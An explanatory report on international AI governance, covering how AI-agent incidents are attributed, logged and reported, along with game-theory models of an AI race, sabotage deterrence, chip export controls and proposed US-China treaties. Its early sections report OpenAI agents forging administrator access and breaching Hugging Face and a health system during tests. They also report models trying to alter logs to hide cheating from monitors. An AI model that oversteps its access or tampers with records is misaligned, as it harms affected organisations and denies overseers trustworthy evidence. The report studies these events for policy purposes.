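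A state that wanted to hide an attack would leave out the identifier, so identifiers would mainly help with accidents. They might fail even in the accidents where they are most needed, because an agent working through someone else's account may not carry its own identifier, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly through other organisations' services. An attacker could also steal a company's key and use it to frame that company. This is a realistic worry because OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key for one of OpenAI's own systems and used it to forge administrator access. Identifiers would also make it easier for websites to track the people agents work for, unless they named only the developer.

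### Preserving logs

An identifier shows whose agent it was but not what the owner told it to do. To find that out, investigators need the agent's instructions, a record of its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI could explain the Hugging Face breach because it had such records, and it found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of past runs.

A state suspected of an attack keeps the records, so it could order the attack and later produce a log in which an agent appears to have made a mistake. Depositing hashes of the logs with an outside body as the logs are created, as in the proposed checks on data centres, would prevent later changes, but it would not expose a log that was false from the beginning or an order an official gave in person. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message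 logs to hide cheating, although none of the attempts it observed affected the records its monitors used. Companies would also have to store a lot of data about customers and trade secrets, so a rule might require them to keep logs only for agents with internet access or hacking ability, and only for a fixed period.

### Requiring companies to report

Developers now decide for themselves whether to disclose a breach by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament they would welcome a legal duty to disclose breaches. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting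 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics says companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

The reporting deadline is undecided. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions an existing Australian rule that gives companies 72 hours to disclose an intrusion. If a 72-hour limit had applied from the day OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, the government would have known by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did. It would still have waited 57 days, because a company can't report a breach before noticing it. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents. Short deadlines also make reports less reliable, and a mistaken early report that blamed a foreign state could do more harm than a late one.

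The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require reports of only a few kinds of incident, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. The bill would also exempt events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Both OpenAI breaches began in tests, so a company could argue that it had no duty to report either.

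National laws are also limited in a dispute between rivals because either government could withhold the reports it receives. A Chinese company might report to Beijing, for example, and Beijing could decide not to tell Washington. A secret state laboratory would probably report to no one outside its government.

### Investigating together

OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing evidence that neither could interpret fully alone. Two governments could do something similar without opening their networks to each other. Each would hash the stolen credentials it had found and compare hashes with the other, and a match would show that they were looking at the same incident. This is safe for long random passwords but not for IPv4 internet addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can hash them all to find the one that matches. More elaborate cryptographic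 methods can compare lists of addresses safely.

A match would connect two investigations but leave open whether the attack was intentional. Outside experts could examine the logs, as METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, did for OpenAI. But OpenAI asked them to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A government under suspicion could restrict investigators in the same way, and it might reasonably fear that a full inquiry would expose its security weaknesses. The accuser might be just as reluctant to reveal how it detected the attack.

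Even a thorough investigation may not persuade the other side. After the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in March 2010, experts from South Korea and several Western countries concluded within eight weeks that a North Korean torpedo had hit it. North Korea denied this and offered to send its own inspectors, but the South refused, and China never endorsed the finding. Washington and Beijing would be more likely to accept the same result if they chose the investigators and agreed what records to preserve before an incident gave either of them something to hide.

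## Choosing between racing, restraint and sabotage

A government that thinks its rival is close to a capability threshold can speed up its own work, hold back in the hope that the rival does too, or try to stop the rival. It may have to choose before it knows what the rival has. The result also depends on the rival's choice, so researchers often study the problem with game theory.

### Two games with different remedies

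The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both stay silent. In an AI race with this structure, both states would prefer joint restraint to a joint race, yet each would do better by racing whatever the other did. Proof that its rival was holding back would not persuade a state to do the same, because the state could get ahead by racing.

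In the stag hunt, a game named after an example of Rousseau's, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to do the same. If the AI race works the same way, good verification could be enough to end it, since neither state wants to race against a rival that is holding back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out which game two states would be playing. In their model, two identical states simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to safety. One is certain to reach AGI first and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the slower state's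 chance falls to *x*. If either races, both face an expected harm *c* from accidents, misuse or war.

Racing while the other holds back therefore raises a state's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The value of that improvement is:

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *g* is greater than *c*, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *g* is less than *c*, they are in a game like the stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

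Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100, reaching it second is worth 40, and a state that holds back alone has a 30% chance of being first. Then *g* is 0.2 × 60, or 12. The outcomes for two different values of *c* are:

| What the states do | If *c* is 5 | If *c* is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races alone | 77 for the racer, 53 for the other | 62 for the racer, 38 for the other |
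| Both race | 65 each | 50 each |

With a cost of 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 65 each, instead of the 70 they would get if both held back. With a cost of 20, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 62 instead of 70, but a state that holds back against a racing rival gets 38 instead of 50. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back.

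With the same payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also holding back exceeds *g*/*c*. This threshold is 12/20, or 60%, when the cost is 20, and 30% when the cost is 40. If the cost is below 12, the ratio is above one, so even certainty that the rival is holding back is not enough.

Small disagreements about risk can therefore change which game applies. If a disaster is a loss of 1,000 on this scale, an expected loss of 5 corresponds to a 0.5% chance of disaster and an expected loss of 20 to a 2% chance. The game changes at 1.2%, and nobody can estimate the danger of AGI that precisely.

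Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the danger alike. If Washington rated it at 5 and Beijing rated it at 20, Washington would race whatever Beijing did. Knowing this, Beijing would do better to race too. One government's low estimate of the danger is thus enough to start a race that the other would have preferred to avoid.

Another assumption in the model is that one racing state creates all the danger and a second adds none, which makes holding back alone look pointless. If the second racer increased the harm to each state by more than 12, either state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. Which assumption is more accurate probably depends on the danger. A single uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, but one is more likely to emerge from two hurried programmes than from one.

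It is reasonable to assume even odds when two states are level, and that is also when speed matters most. A state with a 95% chance of winning can add at most five percentage points by racing. On the figures above, those points are worth 3, which is less than even the lower figure for the loss from haste.

### When the race lasts for years

Governments can change pace as they learn more, so a model with a single choice is too simple. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the states collect returns from ordinary progress. Each state gets *C* if both hold back and *D* if both race. A state that races alone gets *F*.

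Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and each will race permanently if it sees the other break the agreement. Holding back remains worthwhile as long as:

*c* + (*p* / (1 − *p*))(*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*F* − *D*)

The left side is what a cheater eventually loses, and the right side is what it gains before the punishment starts. In the prisoner's dilemma above, *g* = 12 and *c* = 5. If *C* = 3, *D* = 1 and *F* = 4, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 23 and the right side is 3.9, so restraint is the better choice. If the chance is 50%, the left side is 7 and the right side is 7.5, so cheating pays. The two sides are equal when the chance is about 47%.

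An agreement could therefore work well for years and collapse when AGI seemed imminent. States must also detect a violation before they can punish it, so a round effectively lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, it has a 46% chance of arriving within a year. At those odds, monthly checks might sustain an agreement, but it would be close to useless if violations took a year to discover.

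Permanent punishment is also dangerous when evidence is poor. If there is a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, there is a 40% chance that one will end the agreement within ten years even though nobody has cheated. Governments could instead race for a limited period and then return to restraint, but this milder punishment would deter cheating less.

The basic game in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both states end up sabotaging each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Cooperation depends heavily on shared risk in both RAND studies, but Root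 is more pessimistic about the effect of repetition.

### How good detection has to be

A simple calculation shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *P* the chance of being caught. On average, cheating brings:

(1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*

This is below zero, and cheating does not pay, when:

*P* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

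If the gain is 10 and the loss is 5, the chance of detection must exceed 10/15, or two-thirds.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain if undetected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as large | 91% |
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times as large | 20% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

The formula assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the whole gain. That is reasonable if inspectors find a secret training run in its first week and stop it. If they find it after the finished model has already given its owner a decisive lead, the cheater keeps the gain but still suffers the penalty. Deterrence then requires *P* to exceed *G*/*L*, the rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, *G*/*L* is 2, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

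Timely detection is hardest when the rivals are close. Suppose a hidden project would take three months to give a state a decisive lead if the rivals start level, but 15 months if the cheater starts a year behind. A verifier with a 30% chance of finding the project within a year has only about an 8.5% chance of finding it within three months. To deter cheating, the loss from being caught would then have to be almost 11 times the gain from going undetected. Over 15 months, the chance of detection rises to 36%, and a loss less than twice the gain would be enough.

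The other state must also be willing and able to impose the loss. Trade sanctions may look minor to a government that expects to dominate the world economy and may be strong enough to resist them by the time they begin. Destroying the cheater's project would instead take away the prize itself.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states already deter each other with the threat of sabotage. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. In this account, if one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. They have reason to do so whether or not they expect that state to keep control of its AI, because an AI that escaped control could threaten everyone, and one that stayed under control could leave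 every other state at its owner's mercy.

Their example of how sabotage might escalate has five steps:

1. Spies read developers' messages and watch their staff and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly corrupt training, steal weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

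Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They consider MAIM the default situation, which needs no treaty as long as both sides recognise it. To keep it stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They compare the agreement not to fortify to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

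*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its concern about a small lead on an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI. If this made progress ten times faster, a developer could achieve a decade's worth in a year. A four-week lead would then equal 40 weeks of progress at the old pace. Each government might reasonably conclude that it must not let the other begin first.

MAIM is also supposed to make a race between states less dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, and that Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. Officials afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10%. The threat of sabotage could restrain them when concern about safety did not.

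CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that Washington consider military strikes, including preventive ones, if a surprise breakthrough put China on course to reach AGI first. Iran has already attacked data centres, bombing Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of what would follow a strike on American or Chinese territory.

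### Where the threat could fail

Deterrence works best when both sides know what will provoke a response. Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that AI progress offers no obvious line. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and few in others. Even fully automated AI research may not provide a clear line. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks between March and October 2026 without crossing any threshold that an outsider could recognise.

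Hendrycks and colleagues describe setting thresholds for escalation as an open-ended problem that states will have to keep working on. Their theory relies less on a fixed threshold than on fear of sabotage, which a developer must expect whenever any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. This may encourage caution, but it also lets the most nervous government decide when an attack begins.

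A government would also need to know how far its rival had progressed. Mazarr doubts that intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and fears that both sides would study each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and colleagues reply that espionage is fairly easy, since a single unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program can expose a company's work. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was building a dangerous model. Stolen messages could reveal more than satellite images, but a warning sign that is wrong more than two-thirds of the time is a poor basis for an attack, and the equipment for confidential inspections is still mostly at the design stage.

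The two sides disagree most sharply about whether sabotage would work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Mazarr replies that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons.

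Both may be right, because stopping one training run is much easier than stopping a national programme. Huawei's large campus at Horinger holds roughly 3% of the computing power China is estimated to have access to. Destroying it would interrupt whatever was running there, but engineers could restart from a saved copy elsewhere. Hidden sites would make a complete attack harder still, and as algorithms improve, a state can do more with whatever computing power survives. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI development may one day need less centralised computing, and suggest that inspections could then replace some of the threats.

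Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault can delay a project, but it cannot deter the next one, because the victim does not know that anyone attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues think saboteurs could hide their attacks this way because training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. A government could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate against its rival.

Sabotage could also create the imbalance it is meant to prevent. If two states are three weeks apart and one delays the other by six months, the attacker gains a lead of about six months. The victim then has a strong reason to retaliate quickly. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block any attack, so both sides would want to strike early.

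He also thinks the nuclear analogy is backwards. Cold War deterrence worked largely because each superpower could retaliate after absorbing a first strike, which made striking first futile. MAIM instead depends on a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit the danger by favouring cyberattacks and making each side's intentions clear, but even if a state says clearly when it will attack, its rival must still judge whether that moment has come.

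Mazarr's case depends on progress being gradual. He concedes that leaders might act differently if a single dramatic threshold appeared, or if they believed one was near. He says most reports of Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing does not yet see such a moment coming. This makes an attack less likely for now, but it also means that the leaders who are supposed to be restrained may not be thinking about the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues consider the default.

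### Export controls as containment

Washington tries to hold China back mainly by restricting its supply of chips. Unlike an attack on a data centre, an export control destroys nothing, can be reversed and is a familiar tool of economic policy. But it works slowly, so it is better at preserving an existing lead than at stopping a project that is weeks from completion.

The United States has both loosened and tightened its chip controls since introducing the first broad ones in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100 and has more memory. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls by limiting shipments to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power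 and smugglers had been rerouting chips.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue for controls on chips because chips are much easier to restrict than algorithms or data. They report a correlation of 96.5% between the compute used to train models and the models' performance. They would require a licence for each sale of advanced chips, notice of any resale or move, visits to check that the chips were still there, and proof of disposal when they wore out. They say their main aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, which cannot be deterred as a great power can. Denying chips to China would be harder, because China can pay smugglers more, rent chips abroad and build its own chip industry.

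The correlation also covers a very wide range of models and is much less informative about two that are close together. DeepSeek-R1, for example, matched Grok 3 with far less compute. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres, but this is probably true only of large ones.

A rough calculation suggests how long controls might delay China. American companies own about 14 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies are known to own. If China's computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, in line with worldwide chip sales, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, its effective computing power grows about 7.5-fold a year. China would then reach today's American level in about 16 months. If smuggled and rented chips are included, the gap is nearer fivefold and the delay falls to nine to ten months.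 That is close to the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4, though the match may be partly luck, since no single developer uses all of a country's chips.

On this estimate, controls delay China by months, and smuggling and rental cancel a large part of the effect. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that a few months could be valuable if AI begins to automate research during them. They can also point out that developers need chips to run models as well as train them, so a state with fewer chips could run fewer copies of an equally good model.

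The main objections to controls concern China's response. Controls give China a reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually remove the American advantage. They also give it a reason to conceal the foreign chips it obtains, which makes any later agreement harder to verify. Finally, controls may change China's choice between racing and sabotage. In the example above, two evenly matched states that both hold back can expect 70 each. If controls cut China's chance of being first from 50% to 10%, its expected result falls to 46. Racing becomes less attractive if it can no longer improve China's odds by much, but sabotage that restored even odds could raise its expected result by up to 24.

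Containment seems most dangerous when it appears both successful and permanent. A government that expected the controls to loosen in return for restraint would have more to lose by attacking. But controls will not necessarily provoke an attack. China has lived with them for four years, and theft, distillation and smuggling are much safer ways to catch up.

### Making victory and attack less valuable

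Most of these incentives depend on the difference between coming first and coming second. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that nuclear-armed states would remain too dangerous to invade unless AGI made possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. If he is right, the difference is smaller than many people suppose.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Fearon stresses that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37%. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys or isolating its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker,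 because the other state could deliver a bomb by underwater drone or smuggle one in.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. In his view, nuclear weapons have turned great-power conflicts from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, which depend on how much risk each side will accept.

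If he is right, the prisoner's dilemma above could disappear. Suppose coming first is worth only 20 more than coming second, instead of 60. The gain from racing alone then falls from 12 to 4, less than even the lower cost of 5, so neither state would want to race against a rival that was holding back.

Fearon thinks the winner could still gain something. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. States might also respond to new threats by expanding or dispersing their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. His argument is mainly about territory and political control, but a state that was safe from invasion could still lose a great deal of wealth and influence, and leaders may race for those too.

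Leaders might also simply disagree with him. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, therefore asks how a state could deter an attack on its AI projects by a rival that believed it was about to lose. He describes three approaches:

- *Protect and pre-empt.* The state guards, conceals or duplicates its data centres so that an attack would probably fail. It might also attack the rival's weapons first, at the risk of a wider war.
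- *Threaten and respond.* The state promises to retaliate, so that even a successful attack would cost too much.
- *Reassure and reward.* The state makes peace more attractive to the rival, for example by being open about its work or sharing technology.

Protection costs money before anyone attacks, and a rival can look for whatever remains unprotected. Protection also deters poorly when an attack takes little effort, since a hacker with a 5% chance of success may still think it worth trying. Threats require less spending but are harder to believe. A nuclear power can credibly threaten war over a large missile attack, but hardly over a corrupted data file. It also cannot retaliate until it knows who was responsible. An explicit red line makes a threat clearer but may show the rival how far it can safely go.

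Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack. It could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or imitate the results, and try to put them to use faster. In that case, bombing American laboratories would be self-defeating. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the basic assumption of the race model would fail if coming second were more profitable than coming first.

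Mueller and David Frelinger develop the idea of protection into a strategy called AGI Rideout. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and to find ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons a rival produces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The model is the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable as each grew confident that it could survive a first strike and respond. A government that expects to withstand a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about when it happens, so the strategy should be useful whether America or China reaches AGI first or both reach it at once.

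Mazarr proposes a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Washington would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and prepare the whole country for AI-related harm. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against terrorists and uncontrolled AI agents as well as China.

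Resilience would be a safer choice than sabotage for two states that are nearly level, because it does not require either to know exactly how far the other has got. But it would take years and a great deal of money, and it would do little to make AI itself safer, since two well-protected states could still race to build a system that neither could control.

Some forms of protection would also make restraint harder to verify. Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would help it survive an attack but prevent a rival from counting it. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want data centres to remain visible and vulnerable. A state could avoid part of this conflict between protection and verification by declaring its sites and protecting them with guards, spare equipment and better network security. Inspectors could then find the chips even if an attacker could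 not easily destroy them.

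## Proposed agreements between the United States and China

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks anyone designing limits on AI should study the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Early that year the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have reassured each side, but they would also have given each a chance to spy. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Daley considers the episode relevant because an AI inspection could also reassure one government by exposing another.

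### Why a useful check may reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that monitoring is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although doing so could save them a great deal of money. Monitoring must reveal enough of a state's weapons programme to assure a rival that the state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An agreement is possible only if the least access that would satisfy one side is no more than the other can safely give. If Washington needed to inspect 20 Chinese data centres and Beijing could safely open only ten, they might fail to agree even though both preferred limits to a race.

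How hard it is to meet both conditions depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies technologies that have both civilian and military uses. If those uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a site closely. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, a close examination exposes many unrelated secrets.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | What else would inspectors learn? |
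|---|---|---|
| Missiles in fixed silos | Usually, even from a distance | Little |
| Nuclear power plants | Yes, with inspections | Little about other military forces |
| Biotechnology | Often not, since one tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon | Valuable commercial processes |
| Large AI data centres | They can see the site but not its purpose | Possibly commercial, intelligence and military work |

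In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are deeply entangled. For example, software that plans deliveries can also plan military supply lines. To tell which it was doing, inspectors might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the owner used them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI itself will fail.

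Daley applies the same theory to large training runs and is less pessimistic, because the clusters they need are visible and depend on few suppliers. But records of what the chips were doing could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work.

More advanced monitoring could even make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a loop in which a state shares less data because it fears what its rival might infer. The rival then becomes less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the inspected state more fearful. AI could speed up the loop, because software that finds a forbidden run in a set of records can also extract secrets from them, perhaps years later.

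Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of the nuclear test ban pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible but hard to do, and governments still had to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

The proposed data-centre checks that release only hashes and verdicts are meant to escape the loop. They need what Daley calls "filterability", which means that the inspected state can confirm exactly what information left its site. Nobody has shown that equipment can achieve this against a hostile government. For large training runs, the dead zone may therefore be an engineering problem. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism seems better founded for rules on how armies use finished models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

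### Marking military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise rather than restricting AI development. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, whose members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and accept audits. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from a member.

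Deliberate choices have separated military and civilian technology before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although it was not done to help inspectors.

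Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and can require the companies they buy from to comply.

A cartel should be easier to negotiate than a limit on AI because no state would have to slow down, but for the same reason it would do little about a race to AGI. A state could also leave the marks off a secret weapon. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small and brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals. People who doubt that the second condition would hold have proposed much stricter agreements.

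### A ban on large training runs

In November 2025 Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to control such a system, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction, which many experts estimate, would be unacceptable.

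The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using today's models. The treaty would have banned the training run for DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the compute limit.

The draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not keep models below R1's level for long. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 could achieve what took about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when R1 came out in January 2025. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

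An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. Member states would find existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services to check on each other. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed.

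The proposal calls for almost every country to join eventually. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The proposed treaty's supporters acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, end the American lead, hurt the AI industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that inspections might expose secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider the AI race more dangerous, so a government that rated that danger much lower would have little reason to sign.

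### Developing AI slowly and in public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a detailed scenario of what it thinks governments should do. In the project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends the deal and predicts what would follow from it.

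Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the main steps:

1. *Control new chips.* Chip factories sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the shipments.
2. *Find existing chips.* Investigators trace them through the sales records of manufacturers and designers.
3. *Move the chips to monitored sites.* Each country sends auditors to the other's data centres and installs monitoring equipment, which would take one to two years to develop.
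4. *Raise the limit together.* Companies keep building better models, but only up to a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate.
5. *Pause before superintelligence.* In the mid-2030s development stops at about the level of the most brilliant people. AIs at that level then help researchers learn how to make more powerful ones safe.

Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs would become public immediately. The main purpose is to help governments and companies make better decisions, and the second is to make it harder for them to abuse their power. Publication would also ease the conflict between transparency and security, because inspectors could not steal information that was already public, though it would not protect military or intelligence work on the same chips.

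The two countries would also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own by doing so.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Size of training runs, and dangerous research | Capability of models, and progress in algorithms |
| What happens to computing power | Governments gather the chips and monitor their use | It keeps growing at monitored sites |
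| Who checks | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Each country's auditors, and anyone who reads the published research |
| What deters cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | The threat to destroy each other's chips |
| When it ends | When superintelligence can be built safely | Around 2040 in the scenario, if researchers have made AI safe |

### How much a hidden project could achieve

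According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a state hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

The project has also estimated how much AI computing power China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. Its 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world total, so the 1.5% in Alexander's account is slightly above that range. The median estimate, before allowing for the chance of discovery, was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. To hide that many, China would need at least 15 sites if none could hold more than 100,000.

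At 40% of their rated speed, 1.5 million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than three weeks and one of 10²⁴ in about half an hour. Plan A therefore cannot count on preventing every secret run, so it relies on the legal projects having so many more chips that a secret project cannot overtake them. The scenario therefore lets computing power grow while holding back algorithms, because a hidden laboratory can learn a new method from others but cannot easily get more chips.

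The same hidden chips would be much more dangerous under the draft treaty. If everyone else had stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP, a cheater that completed a 10²⁷ FLOP run could be far ahead. The treaty therefore needs better detection than Plan A, though it would also leave fewer new chips for a cheater to divert.

A much more efficient algorithm could undermine Plan A's calculation. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argues that researchers will probably find such an algorithm and publish it, making it available to every hidden project. He proposes restricting publication and stationing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant replies that both governments would then know the algorithm and could run it in secret. The risk depends largely on whether the best methods need large numbers of chips. Evidence from Gundlach and colleagues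 suggests that most past gains did.

### What happens if the deal collapses

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a breakdown of the deal is probably a bigger danger than a covert project, and an underrated one. Arms agreements often end early. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in 2023, and it expired in 2026.

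If the Plan A deal collapsed, both countries would have far more chips than when it began and could use them all to race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that this race would be much faster and more dangerous than the one the deal had prevented. How much that matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a deal, 2% if the deal holds and 30% if it collapses. Signing reduces the overall risk only if the chance of collapse is below:

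(10 − 2) / (30 − 2) ≈ 29%

If the risk is instead 90% without a deal and 99% after a deal collapses, signing is worthwhile unless the chance of collapse exceeds about 91%. These percentages are illustrative, but they help explain why Plan A appeals more to pessimists about AI than to people who expect the race to go fairly well.

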